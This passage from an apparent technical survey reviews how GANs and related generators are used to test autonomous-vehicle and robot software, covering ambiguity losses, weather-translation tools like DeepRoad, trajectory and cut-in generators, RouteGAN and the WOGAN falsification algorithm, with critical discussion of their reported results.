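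This could be a useful test because planning software that makes room for merging cars but brakes for cut-ins might switch back and forth between the two responses or misjudge who will go first. *An Approach to Generating Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a GAN for ramp merges that includes a model of which vehicle has priority, which is hard to predict when the driver on the ramp is aggressive.

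### Where the translation breaks down

The loss is lowest when every category is equally probable, so the mixed event could still lower L from 2.69 to 1.91 by resembling hard braking as much as it resembles a cut-in or a merge. That is possible here, because the driver could swerve in and then brake, but the target becomes absurd with more categories. Suppose there are ten, including U-turns and reversing out of a parking space. A clear cut-in then has a loss of 9.04, an even mixture of cut-in and merge has 6.17, and the minimum is 3.25. Half of the possible reduction would come from making the event resemble the eight other manoeuvres.

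Many of those mixtures do not exist. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, point out that a vehicle that could be either a pick-up or an SUV is realistic, but one that could be either an SUV or a bicycle is hard to imagine. Their method, AmbiGuess, avoids the problem by training a separate generator for each chosen pair of categories. A CAN for traffic could similarly aim for equal probabilities only within plausible pairs.

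A more basic objection is that the loss rewards ambiguity between known categories rather than novelty outside them. The slip-road driver combines two familiar manoeuvres, but a load falling off a lorry fits neither of them, nor hard braking. A manoeuvre head with separate yes-or-no outputs might give all three categories a probability of 0.01, which would make L 4.63, not far below the 5.70 of the textbook cut-in. The loss thus penalises a scenario almost as heavily for fitting no category as for fitting one too well. If the probabilities have to sum to 1, the head cannot indicate that nothing fits, and it may confidently assign the falling load to a wrong category. The realism head would also reject the load, as an ordinary GAN's discriminator would.

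Weiss and colleagues showed that ambiguity and unfamiliarity need different detectors. They generated images that could be either of two handwritten digits, such as a 3 drawn over an 8, and compared 16 methods for flagging inputs that a classifier is likely to get wrong. They scored each method on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A method that uses the entropy of the classifier's probabilities scored 0.97 at telling the ambiguous digits from ordinary ones, but 0.79 when the unusual inputs were pictures of clothes. A method that measures how far the classifier's internal activity is from any seen in training scored 0.31 on the ambiguous digits and 0.98 on the clothes. They had added ambiguous digits to the training data so that such digits would be familiar, which makes the contrast sharper than it might be in practice.

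The same experiments suggest that a CAN's style head may be poor at recognizing ambiguity. The classifiers' two most likely answers matched the intended pair for 95% of the ambiguous test images when training had included ambiguous digits, but for only 32% when it had not. A style head is closer to the second case, because it trains only on real examples, most of which presumably have a clear category. When Weiss and colleagues looked through the 300 digits that had most confused a classifier, out of a standard set of 10,000, they found only 18 that seemed ambiguous to them. Many of the others were ordinary digits that the classifier handled badly, or were not valid digits at all. A generator that learns to confuse a classifier can therefore succeed without producing anything a person would call ambiguous.

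An ambiguous scenario may also be easy to drive. If the slip-road driver enters 6 metres ahead of the tested car, travelling 4 metres per second slower, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. At 60 metres and the same speed difference, it is 15 seconds, and the tested car hardly has to react. Both events involve the same lanes and kind of movement, so the manoeuvre head could give them the same probabilities, and therefore the same L.

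Finally, the result depends on how the engineer defines the labels. If the engineer had put cut-ins and merges into a single "lane change" category, the slip-road event would be a clear example of it, and L would penalise the same scenario it favoured before.

### Possible repairs

One response to the labelling problem is to let an algorithm find the categories. *Using Multimodal Foundation Models and Clustering for Improved Style Ambiguity Loss* (Baker, 2024) moved the style ambiguity loss from GANs to diffusion models, which produce better images, and replaced the labelled styles with groups of similar pictures. A follow-up, *Style Ambiguity Loss Using CLIP* (Baker, 2024), compared three versions of the loss. One used a CAN's style head, one measured each picture's similarity to the style names, and one measured each picture's distance from the centres of clusters in the unlabelled pictures.

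The choice of training pictures mattered as much as the method. When the models were trained on about 20,000 paintings from ten styles, viewers gave the clustering version 3.33 out of 5 for novelty and the CAN version 2.73. With the full collection of about 80,000 paintings, the scores were 2.76 and 2.78. Each score was based on only five images. Baker also left the original diffusion model out of the viewer study, so we can't tell from it whether any of these losses made the pictures more novel than the original model's.

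Clustering traffic scenarios would save the work of labelling them and might find groups that no engineer had named. But the groups would still come from recorded driving, and the loss would still favour scenarios that fall between them. The groups might also reflect something irrelevant, such as the length of the recording.

A third term in the generator's loss could account for difficulty. If F is the probability that the system under test passes, the generator would minimise its realism loss plus a·L + b·F, with weights a and b. A simulator usually can't supply the gradients that training needs, so the engineer would have to train another network to predict F from earlier test runs. The weights would also need tuning. Sbai and colleagues found that their ambiguity loss worked best with a weight of 1 for handbags and 5 for clothes, and they had only two terms to balance. If b is too large,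 the generator may keep producing one type of crash, and if it is too small, most of the ambiguous scenarios may be harmless.

Another option is to take the categories from the system under test, so that an input is ambiguous when the system cannot clearly assign it to one category. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) did this for image classifiers in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*. Their program, Mimicry, blends images from an already trained GAN until the classifier under test gives two classes nearly equal probabilities. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) lists this approach, called boundary testing, among the methods that search for inputs that are both novel and valid. Mimicry is the closest tested method to a CAN for testing, although it has no style ambiguity loss and does not change the generator.

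Mimicry worked well on simple images. People recognised some digit in 96.5% of their judgements of its handwritten digits, and in 88% they recognised one of the two digits that the classifier scored about equally. For photographs of fish and birds, these figures fell to 71% and 25%. Weißl and colleagues suggest that mixing the features of two animals can produce something that people don't recognise at all. Driving scenes are even more complicated, so a CAN that mixed their features might also produce scenes that people don't recognise.

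An ambiguous image, even a well-formed one, has no single correct label for the test oracle to check against. If a shape could be either a 5 or a 6, the tester can't count either answer as a failure. Closed-loop driving tests are better suited to this approach, because a collision is a failure whether the other driver was merging or cutting in.

An engineer could also reward novelty directly, without rewarding ambiguity. Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari (2021) did this in *CreativeGAN*, using a GAN trained on 4,775 bicycle designs. They generated 1,000 bicycles, picked the 20 least like their nearest neighbours in the training data, and identified which part made each one unusual. They then edited the generator so that this part, such as an odd frame, appeared on many different bicycles. Across seven such edits, one measure of novelty rose every time and another rose six times. However, when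 the frame was drastically different from the usual ones, some bicycles had distorted frames or no saddle. The method also did not check whether a bicycle could be ridden.

A tester could use the same approach to make a one-in-10,000 cut-in common without labelling any recordings, provided the generator occasionally produces one. But this kind of novelty concerns only the input. *A Generative Neural Network Framework for Automated Software Testing* (2020) instead trains its generator to produce inputs that make the program under test behave in the most unusual ways. For a car, this would mean rewarding a scenario, even an ordinary merge, when the car responds in a way that no earlier test had produced.

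## What have GANs trained on recorded driving data produced?

Researchers have mostly used GANs trained on recorded driving to change how camera images look or to generate the movements of other vehicles. Song and colleagues found GANs in 16 of the 91 studies they reviewed and diffusion models in 28. A GAN study can show that its scenarios resemble recorded ones, that they expose faults in a system under test, or both. A scenario can resemble recorded driving without being a useful test. A failure is also weak evidence on its own, because a network may fail on an image that no camera could have taken.

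### Adding snow and rain to a sunny road

A tester can find out how a car steers in snow by waiting for winter or by adding snow to existing pictures. DeepTest, an earlier tool, drew lines over an image to imitate rain and blended in a smoky haze to imitate fog. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that such pictures look false, so a tester can't tell whether the network or the picture caused a failure. Simple filters also can't produce a snowy road, because snow changes the road and the trees beside it in different ways.

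They used a GAN instead. The ideal training data would be pairs of photographs showing the same stretch of road in sunshine and in snow, with every car in the same place, but such pairs hardly exist. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose UNIT, an image-translation network that learns from two unpaired collections, one sunny and one snowy. Once trained, it adds snow in two steps:

1. An encoder for sunny images compresses the picture into a vector. Ideally, the vector describes the contents of the scene, such as the course of the road and the shapes of the trees, but not the weather.
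2. A generator for snowy images turns the vector into a picture of the same scene in snow.

Another encoder and generator work in the opposite direction. UNIT is trained with three losses. The first penalises any change to a sunny image when it is encoded and then decoded as a sunny image. The second is the usual GAN loss, with a separate discriminator for each kind of weather. The third compares an image with the result of translating it into snow and back, which helps preserve the road in the translated image.

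The sunny images were 20,826 frames from two highway drives released by Udacity, an online education company. All 1,000 snowy training images came from one YouTube video and all 1,000 rainy ones from another, titled "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr", so the GAN could learn from only one snowfall and one rainstorm.

A test also needs an oracle. Zhang and colleagues used metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs and does not require the correct answer to either. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.3 can still check a program that calculates sines, because sin(−x) must equal −sin(x). For a steering network, the relation is

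DNN(τ(i)) = DNN(i),

where i is the sunny image, τ(i) is its snowy or rainy version and DNN is the steering angle that the network predicts. Exact equality would be too strict, so Zhang and colleagues counted an inconsistency only when the two angles differed by more than a threshold.

They tested three steering networks from Udacity's public collection. Autumn calculates how the picture has moved between frames and predicts the steering angle from that movement. Chauffeur combines information from the previous 100 images. The design of the third network, Rwightman, is not public. The numbers of inconsistent frames were:

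| Network and weather | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was the most stable of the three in bad weather at every threshold, although the other two had ranked above it on ordinary images in Udacity's competition.

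Autumn was inconsistent on more than half of the snowy frames. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because it does not use earlier images the way Chauffeur does. The GAN may also contribute, because it translates each frame separately. Its snow may therefore change between frames in ways that real snow would not, and Autumn relies on changes between frames. In rain, Autumn was inconsistent on 5,279 frames at every threshold, so no frame changed the steering by between 10 and 40 degrees. This looks more like a single all-or-nothing failure than separate misjudgements.

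### When steady steering is the wrong rule

A careful driver in snow slows down and leaves a larger gap. The three networks predict only steering, so the rule could not penalise them for this. But if a tester applied it to a whole driving system, a car that correctly slowed from 100 to 60 kilometres per hour would fail. A one-sided rule would suit speed better, such as requiring the car to go no faster in snow than in sunshine. The correct steering can also change, because a driver who can't see the lane markings may follow the tracks of earlier cars. A threshold loose enough to allow such adjustments would miss real errors.

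The rule also compares the network's two answers only with each other, so the counts in the table do not measure whether either answer matched what the human driver did. A network that always steered straight ahead would pass every test, while one that steered wrongly in sunshine and correctly in snow would fail.

Finally, the rule assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the weather changes (label preservation). Translation can break this assumption by removing objects. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) found no observable cars in the rainy and daytime-snow images from TACTIC, a later tool that also changes the weather with a GAN. Suppose a sunny image shows a stopped car ahead and the snowy version shows an empty road. A network that steers around the car in the first image and drives straight on in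 the second is right both times, but DeepRoad would report an inconsistency.

DeepRoad thus found thousands of suspicious outputs from real networks, but did not confirm them as failures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a car steered by a network like Autumn could hit the kerb in snow, but they tested the network on individual recorded frames and never had it drive. A large error on one frame might not matter if the outputs for the next few were correct. Their evidence that the generated images resemble real weather is a visual comparison with frames from YouTube.

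### Would a real photograph expose the same fault?

In the 2021 paper *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, Xu, Souly and Brahma of Volkswagen's innovation centre in California trained YOLOv5, a program that detects objects in images, on 3,511 daytime highway images. They then tested it on 149 real night images and on 149 daytime images that a CycleGAN had turned into night images. CycleGAN, like UNIT, is a GAN that learns from unpaired collections of images.

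They scored the detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms:

| Vehicles | Real night images | GAN night images |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.189 | 0.392 |
| Trucks and buses | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Motorbikes | 0.294 | 0.119 |
| Average of the three | 0.205 | 0.188 |

The averages are close only because the errors cancel out. The detector looked twice as good at finding cars in the GAN images as in real ones, and less than half as good at finding the other vehicles. An engineer who relied on the GAN images would have been too confident in the detector's ability to find cars.

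The GAN may not have caused the whole difference. The real and GAN images came from different drives, so the real night images contained 2,055 cars and 12 motorbikes, while the GAN images contained 996 cars and 21 motorbikes. Xu and colleagues think this difference in counts explains the gap, and they call their results inconclusive on whether GAN images alone can measure a detector's quality. With so few motorbikes, a handful of detections could change the score considerably.

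The detector did make one of the same errors in both sets, mistaking the lower half of a truck for a car in a real night image and in a generated one. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tested car's headlights light only the lower part of a tall vehicle. A tester could have found this weakness without collecting any night images for the test. So GAN images may be more useful for finding possible weaknesses to check than for measuring how often a detector fails.

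The generated images were more clearly useful for training. Adding 3,511 of them to the daytime set raised the average score on real night images from 0.205 to 0.445. Adding only 150 images gave a score of 0.379 with real ones and 0.343 with generated ones. Adding GAN-made daytime images as well slightly improved the scores on both day and night images. Xu and colleagues suggest that these extra images stopped the detector from focusing on the patterns that GANs leave in images. Such patterns could also distort a test if the network being tested reacts to them rather than to the darkness.

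The same team also worked on sharp cut-ins, which were even harder to record than night driving. About eight hours of highway driving contained only 11. The researchers created new ones themselves by moving a virtual vehicle through a game engine and inserting its outline into maps that label each area of a real frame as road, vehicle or something else. A GAN called pix2pixHD then turned these maps into realistic video. The researchers trained a classifier on 97 of these clips, along with real and generated clips of normal driving. When tested on 11 real cut-ins and 11 normal clips, it recognised about two-thirds of the cut-ins, and 88% of its alarms were correct.

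The generated cut-ins therefore resembled real ones closely enough to train a classifier, at least as measured on this small test set. The researchers did not use them to test how a car would respond. A similar method could generate the rare cut-ins that an ordinary GAN almost never produces, but a person would have to choose how the other vehicle moves.

### Using a simulator to arrange the scene

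Attaoui and colleagues also gave the GAN only the job of making images, but they used a search to choose the scenes. Their method, DESIGNATE, tests segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, building or some other category. Each test in their street experiment went through four steps:

1. The search chose a position and direction for the tested car in a virtual town.
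2. The simulator, AirSim, produced a map with the correct label for every pixel.
3. A pix2pixHD generator trained on street photographs from European cities turned the map into a realistic image.
4. The network under test labelled the image, and a program compared its labels with the simulator's map.

This method doesn't need a metamorphic rule because the simulator supplies the correct answer. The score for cars is the number of pixels that both the map and the network label as car, divided by the number that at least one of them labels as car. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network labels 80 of them correctly but also labels 20 road pixels as car, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

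The search used a genetic algorithm both to lower this score and to find images unlike those it had already kept. It ran for 100 generations of 12 candidates. To measure the difference between two images, Attaoui and colleagues compared the features that another neural network extracted from them. Comparing pixels would have been misleading, because turning the car slightly changes almost every pixel but leaves the situation the same.

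They ran every method ten times. For comparison, the network's median score on 500 real street photographs was 0.82.

| Method | Median score | Average score | Median difference between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.54 | 14.97 |
| The same search without the GAN | 0.84 | 0.78 | 12.90 |
| Random scenes with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.69 | 10.99 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 10.11 |
| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 0.68 | 13.21 |

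In at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images, the network identified no car pixels correctly. DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs that a network handles differently, had a slightly lower median score. But Attaoui and colleagues found that most of the failures it found involved distant cars only a few pixels wide, which would hardly affect how a car should drive.

The GAN could also omit a car that was on the simulator's map, and the network would then score badly for correctly identifying the road as empty. To prevent this, DESIGNATE discarded any image on which the network scored more than 0.1 lower than on the simulator's own version. This filter also removes genuine failures that appear only when the scene looks realistic. Nearly every serious failure that remained must also have occurred on the plain simulator image, so it is surprising that the search without the GAN found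 so few of them.

The second experiment used a network that recognises rocks, sand and bedrock for Mars rovers. The search without the GAN achieved a lower median score than DESIGNATE, 0.32 compared with 0.49. Attaoui and colleagues argue that the plain simulator's crude images of Mars caused failures that would not happen with a real camera. This is plausible, but it means that a low score counts as a success in the first experiment and as a sign of unrealistic images in the second, and the scores alone can't show which failures are real.

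Retraining gives better evidence. Attaoui and colleagues added up to 900 generated images to the original training data, retrained the street-image network and tested it on the real photographs. Its median score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 with images from DESIGNATE, compared with 0.86 with images from the search without the GAN, 0.85 with random GAN images and 0.84 with more training on the original photographs alone. On real images of Mars, DESIGNATE raised the score from 0.44 to 0.53, and the search without the GAN raised it to 0.46.

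Training on the images that caused failures helped considerably with real photographs, which suggests that the failures did not come only from odd-looking images. The study therefore provides evidence that the generated images resemble real ones and reveal faults, although the faults are in labelling images, not in driving. The retraining results apply to whole sets of images, so an engineer would still have to inspect any single failure.

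### Generating a cut-in from start to finish

To produce new traffic, rather than change the weather in an image, a GAN has to generate movement, and recorded movements vary in length. *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (Demetriou, Alfsvåg and colleagues, 2023) used cut-ins recorded by Volvo Cars. In each one, a vehicle approached from the left lane, moved in front of the recording car and stayed there for at least two seconds. The data gave the vehicle's position relative to the recording car ten times a second, for three to seven seconds.

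One of their generators, a recurrent conditional GAN, builds a trajectory one point at a time. At each step, it takes new random numbers, a memory of the earlier steps and the user's requested length, and outputs the next position. The discriminator processes the trajectory forwards and backwards and estimates the probability at every step that the trajectory is real.

Training on batches of trajectories is easiest when they are all the same length, so Demetriou and colleagues put trajectories of equal length in the same batch and gave that length to both networks. This let a user ask for a three-second cut-in and get a complete one, not the first three seconds of a longer manoeuvre. Short trajectories are hard to pad with a special symbol, as language models often do with short sequences, because any pair of numbers is a possible position for a car. Repeating the last position would not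 work well either, because filler would make up more than half of the shortest trajectories.

They also tried a design in which an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, learned to turn each trajectory into a fixed-size vector. A Wasserstein GAN then learned to generate new vectors, and another network estimated how long each trajectory should be.

To compare two trajectories, the researchers used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to find the best alignment and then adds up the remaining distances. They compared generated trajectories with real ones in three ways, and also compared subsets of the real data with each other as a baseline:

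| Trajectories | Average distance to the nearest real one | Share of real ones matched | Average distance when paired one to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real (baseline) | 43.28 | 0.875 | 75.2 |
| Recurrent conditional GAN | 30.37 | 0.66 | 430.33 |
| Autoencoder with Wasserstein GAN | 44.70 | 0.56 | 229.91 |

By the first measure, the recurrent GAN's trajectories were closer to real ones than other real trajectories were. A generator can achieve this by producing only the most common kinds of cut-in, and that seems to have happened to some extent. By the second measure, a third of the real trajectories were not the nearest match for any generated one, even though there were four times as many generated trajectories as real ones. The missing third may well include the unusual cut-ins that testers most want.

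The problem is clearer when each generated trajectory is paired with a different real one, so that a generator can't match the same few recordings repeatedly. By this measure, the recurrent GAN was almost six times worse than the baseline, and the other design was about three times worse. Demetriou and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the generated and real data in how often each kind of trajectory occurs, and to some generated samples that are far from realistic.

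The most unusual recordings may not be worth imitating either, because a GAN that reproduced them could also reproduce sensor errors. The researchers used their autoencoder to look for outliers among 2,000 cut-ins, and about 1% stood out strongly. Most of these contained sudden jumps in the distance between the two cars, possibly because the sensors measure the distance to the closest side of the other car, and the closest side changes as that car passes.

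These results are evidence only that the generated trajectories resemble recorded ones, because Demetriou and colleagues did not run them against a driving system. Håkansson and Wall (2021) also tested only for resemblance in *Driving Scenario Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, a master's thesis on highway lane changes written with Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. Their GAN matched the data better than two other generative methods on almost every measure. Results from different studies are hard to compare because, as Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, the field still has no standard measures of scenario quality.

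### From a sketch to a full set of signals

Some vehicle software responds to signals inside the vehicle rather than to traffic. Testing it requires several realistic signals that change together, which are difficult to write by hand. Parthasarathy and Johansson (2021), in *SilGAN*, let the engineer sketch one signal as a few straight lines, such as a speed that stays level and then falls to zero. A GAN fills in the detail and generates the other signals to match. They trained it on about 200,000 snapshots from 19 Volvo buses. Each snapshot covers 512 seconds of vehicle speed, engine speed and selected gear.

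The sketch gives the engineer more control than a category label in an ordinary conditional GAN. The random part of the input still allows many different manoeuvres to fit the same sketch. Parthasarathy and Johansson also searched for and found a stopping manoeuvre that made a short program report that the vehicle was crawling. This shows that generated signals can make software reach a chosen state, which is useful for running rarely used code. But the program was a simple example, and the result did not reveal a fault.

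### Turning up the danger

The recurrent GAN's cut-ins, like replayed recordings, can't respond to the tested car. RouteGAN, by Yin, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Critical Interaction Generation for Planning and Planner Evaluation*, controls one vehicle while the system under test controls the other. At regular intervals, RouteGAN uses the other vehicle's latest position to generate the next point on its own vehicle's route. A smooth curve joins the points.

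The user controls the vehicle's style with a list of numbers between −2 and 2. The first number sets how dangerous the encounter should be. To link this number to danger, Yin and colleagues used a discriminator with three branches. The first checks whether a route looks natural on the given road, the second whether an encounter resembles recorded safe ones, and the third whether it resembles recorded critical ones. Training rewards the generator for satisfying the safe branch when the number is negative and the critical branch when it is positive. Another network predicts the style numbers from the finished route, so the generator has to produce routes that reflect them.

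At a low setting, a RouteGAN vehicle that starts behind another car follows it slowly. Raising the setting makes it drive faster, until it hits the car from behind. If it starts in front of the other car, a high setting makes it stop in the middle of the road or even reverse.

The recordings contained fewer critical encounters than safe ones, so Yin and colleagues created more critical ones by altering safe ones. They changed the timing so that two cars reached the same place at the same time, or bent one car's path so that it crossed another's. Some of the critical encounters RouteGAN learned from were therefore edited recordings rather than real near-misses.

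In tests with RouteGAN, three simple planners collided more often as the danger setting rose from −2 to 2. The first replayed a recorded route without reacting, and its collision rate rose from 4.2% to 95.3%. The second used the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another car, and its rate rose from 1.4% to 24.4%. The third searched for the best acceleration at each moment, and its rate rose from 0% to 6.5%.

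The replay planner's results mainly show that RouteGAN creates conflicts, since a car that never reacts will hit anything in its way. At the highest setting, the third planner crashed about a quarter as often as the second, which suggests that a better planner could have avoided most of the second planner's collisions. According to Yin and colleagues, one reason for these collisions is that the car-following formula assumes the other vehicle will travel along the tested car's path, an assumption that is wrong at intersections.

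This is evidence of real faults, but only in simple planners that change their speed along a fixed route. The collision rates also don't separate crashes a careful driver could have avoided from those nobody could, such as when the vehicle ahead suddenly reverses. Yin and colleagues use pictures of example routes to argue that the encounters are realistic, but did not measure resemblance as Demetriou and colleagues did.

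### Factories, racetracks and drone courses

GANs can also generate the environments that robots move through. In *Evolutionary Single Shot Tokenized GAN for Simulation Environment Generation and Fault Detection* (2025), Bou Maroun, Daou and colleagues did this without recorded driving, using a single map of each kind of environment. They represented a factory, a racetrack and a drone course as grids, with each square labelled as ground, wall or low obstacle, for example. A stack of small GANs learned the patterns in one map at different scales, from the overall layout down to fine detail, and could then produce new maps with similar patterns.

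These GANs learned only to imitate, so the researchers added an evolutionary stage. They made a population of slightly different copies of the trained GAN, ran simulated robots in the maps that each copy produced, and kept the best-scoring copies. They then mixed and altered the weights of those copies to make the next generation. This method does not need gradients from the simulator.

The main measure of difficulty was a risk score, the number of collisions multiplied by the share of time the robot spent close to obstacles. After 100 generations, the average number of collisions had risen from 3.9 to 7.5 and the risk score from 2.21 to 4.39. The share of time near obstacles rose only from 57% to 59%, so almost all of the increase in the risk score came from collisions.

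Bou Maroun and colleagues identified three faults in the control software:

- A flying robot hit another one that approached from outside its field of view, because its avoidance program checked only the direction in which it was travelling.
- A robot that had built up speed did not brake in time for a sharp turn.
- A robot that could not turn on the spot repeatedly hit the walls of a narrow, winding passage.

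Each GAN's new maps also resembled its training map more than they resembled the other two environments. The experiment therefore offers evidence of both faults and resemblance, but only resemblance to a single example, not to real factories or racetracks.

The first fault is the most convincing, because the researchers could trace it to a specific rule in the program. The third is less clear, because the maps' passages became narrower as the maps evolved, and a robot that can't turn on the spot may have had no way through some of them. Bou Maroun and colleagues list playability among the qualities they score, but they report no figures for it. They also did not compare their method with any other, so the same number of simulations on randomly drawn maps might have exposed the same three faults.

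## Can a GAN learn to generate tests that a system fails?

A GAN trained on failing tests instead of ordinary driving would produce more failures, but a tester who already had many failing tests would have little need for the GAN. WOGAN, an algorithm from Åbo Akademi University in Finland, starts with no data and collects its own training examples as it tests. Peltomäki and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and used it to generate roads for the lane-keeping test.

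### OGAN and the search for one failure

WOGAN grew out of an earlier algorithm called OGAN (online GAN), which searches for an input that makes a system break a stated requirement, a task called requirement falsification. OGAN guides the search with a number called robustness, which measures how far a run stayed from breaking the requirement. If a car must stay below 120 miles per hour, a run that peaks at 100 has a robustness of 20 and one that peaks at 110 has a robustness of 10, so even a test that the system passes gives some idea of where to look next. OGAN scales robustness to lie between 0 and 1, where 0 means failure.

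*Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2022) describes OGAN, which uses two networks. A predictor learns from the tests run so far to estimate the robustness of a new one, and a generator turns random numbers into a test. To train the generator, OGAN freezes the predictor, feeds it generated tests and adjusts the generator so that the predicted robustness moves towards 0. It then runs a promising test on the real system, adds the result to its data and retrains both networks.

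Peltomäki and Porres call the predictor a discriminator, but it never compares real examples with generated ones, so OGAN is not a GAN in the usual sense. The generator has no set of real failures to match, and nothing in its training rewards variety. If the predictor gives one test a robustness of 0, always producing that test is optimal for the generator. One counterexample shows that a system breaks a requirement, but an engineer needs several to find the cause. For example, if a car leaves its lane on a left-hand hairpin, a second failure on a gentle right-hand bend would show that the problem is not limited to sharp turns.

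In one experiment, OGAN chose the throttle and brake settings for a simulated automatic transmission. One of the three requirements was that the car stay below 35 miles per hour for the first four seconds if the engine stayed below 3,000 revolutions per minute throughout. OGAN found a violation in all 50 attempts, after 22.8 runs on average. The first 20 runs did not use the generator, so the generator typically needed only a few more. A rival method averaged 68.7 runs in an experiment by its own developers.

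Peltomäki and Porres attribute this speed mostly to OGAN's first guesses rather than to learning. A newly trained generator tends to output values near the middle of each range, which makes the throttle and brake settings nearly constant, and constant settings easily break these requirements.

### How WOGAN makes its own training data

WOGAN keeps the predictor, now called the analyzer, but trains its generator as a Wasserstein GAN, which Peltomäki and colleagues chose for the variety of its output. In their lane-keeping experiment, each road had a fitness equal to the largest share of the car's body that left the lane. High fitness therefore means failure in the 2022 paper, and a test failed if its fitness exceeded 0.95. The algorithm works as follows:

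1. Generate 60 random roads, run the car on each and record the fitness.
2. Train the analyzer on all the roads run so far, so that it can predict a road's fitness from its five curvatures.
3. Sort these roads into ten bins by fitness and draw a batch of 32, favouring the high-fitness bins. Low-fitness roads have some chance of selection early on, but very little by the end.
4. Train the Wasserstein GAN on this batch as if it were a set of real examples.
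5. Generate new roads, discard the invalid ones and let the analyzer predict the fitness of the rest. The first road needs a prediction of at least 0.95 to be accepted. The threshold then drops by 5% for each new candidate, so the tenth needs only about 0.60.
6. Run the car on the accepted road, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Random search finds about one failure in 39 roads, so the first 60 roads probably contain only one or two failures. At first, the GAN learns mostly from roads on which the car partly left its lane. Some of the variations it produces are harder to drive, and these enter later batches. An ordinary GAN imitates its training examples, which is useful here because those examples become steadily more dangerous.

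Using an analyzer to screen roads before simulation works only if similar roads usually have similar fitness. Peltomäki and colleagues state this assumption, but their own example of two nearly identical roads with fitnesses of 0.26 and 0.99 is an exception. An analyzer would probably predict about the same fitness for both. Wrongly accepting the easy road would waste one simulation, but wrongly rejecting the hard one would leave the failure undiscovered.

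The filter saves time because the networks are small. For each road, WOGAN took about 0.15 seconds for training and other calculations and about five seconds to check whether candidates were valid, while each simulation took more than 20 seconds.

Describing roads by their curvatures also saves time, because it raises the share of random roads that are valid from 0.36% to 48%. Collecting the first 60 valid roads therefore takes about 125 candidates instead of nearly 17,000. But WOGAN can generate only roads that fit this description. Every road in the experiment had only five short stretches, so WOGAN could not have found a failure that occurs only after a longer drive.

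### Two hours of lane-keeping tests

Peltomäki and colleagues ran WOGAN, random search and the genetic algorithm Frenetic 20 times each, for two hours per run. The averages were:

| | WOGAN | Frenetic | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads tested | 253.8 | 201.3 | 337.7 |
| Failing tests | 31.3 | 21.5 | 8.7 |
| Share of roads that failed | 12.3% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| Fitness over the last fifth of the run | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
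| Diversity of the failing tests | 11.5 | 16.9 | 16.4 |

WOGAN found the most failures, and its lead over Frenetic was statistically significant, but it also tested more roads. Frenetic started with roads of about 20 points, while WOGAN's had six, and longer roads take longer to simulate. At its own failure rate, Frenetic would have found about 27 failures in 254 roads. Its roads near the end of each run were also closer to failure on average.

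The experiment therefore shows, as Peltomäki and colleagues conclude, that WOGAN can roughly match a good genetic algorithm, even without Frenetic's built-in methods for altering roads. WOGAN was less consistent, however, with a standard deviation of 11.6 in its failure count, compared with 6.7 for Frenetic.

The researchers measured the diversity of a run by converting each failing road into a list of 74 changes of direction and taking the median distance across all pairs of lists. This measure favours Frenetic, because a road built from 20 points can bend more often than one built from six.

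The comparison with random search is fairer because it used the same six-point roads as WOGAN. WOGAN's failures were 30% less diverse than those found by random search, and Peltomäki and colleagues accept that their data suggest a loss of diversity.

However, a method can have a lower median distance without finding fewer kinds of failure. Suppose random search finds nine very different failures, and WOGAN finds the same nine plus 22 near-copies of one of them. WOGAN's median distance would be close to zero, even though it found every failure that random search did. Counting groups of similar failures would avoid this problem.

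### Aiming for every failing test

In 2024, Peltomäki and Porres set a more ambitious goal in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*. Their ideal generator would be equally likely to produce any failing test, so one that always produced the same failing road would not qualify. The trained generator is now the main product, and engineers can use it to produce new tests later or retrain it when the software changes. Peltomäki and Porres suggest that retraining may take less work than starting again, but they did not test this.

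The 2024 version uses robustness instead of fitness, so low numbers now mean failure. For example, a road on which at most 26% of the car leaves the lane had a fitness of 0.26. Its robustness before scaling is its distance from the limit, 0.95 − 0.26 = 0.69. A road on which 99% of the car leaves the lane has a robustness of 0. WOGAN now draws its training batches mainly from the half of its tests with the lowest robustness, narrowing to the lowest tenth by the end.

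Nobody knows the full set of failing tests for a complicated system, so there is no direct way to check whether a generator samples from it uniformly. Peltomäki and Porres use two kinds of score instead. For the diversity score, a program sorts the tests into groups whose members are all similar to one another, then divides the number of groups by the number of tests. If 300 tests fall into 30 groups, the score is 0.1.

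The quantile scores measure how close the tests come to failure. A quarter of the tests have robustness at or below the lower score, and three quarters have robustness at or below the upper score. A good generator has low quantile scores and a high diversity score.

The researchers compared WOGAN with uniform random sampling on 16 benchmarks, including these four:

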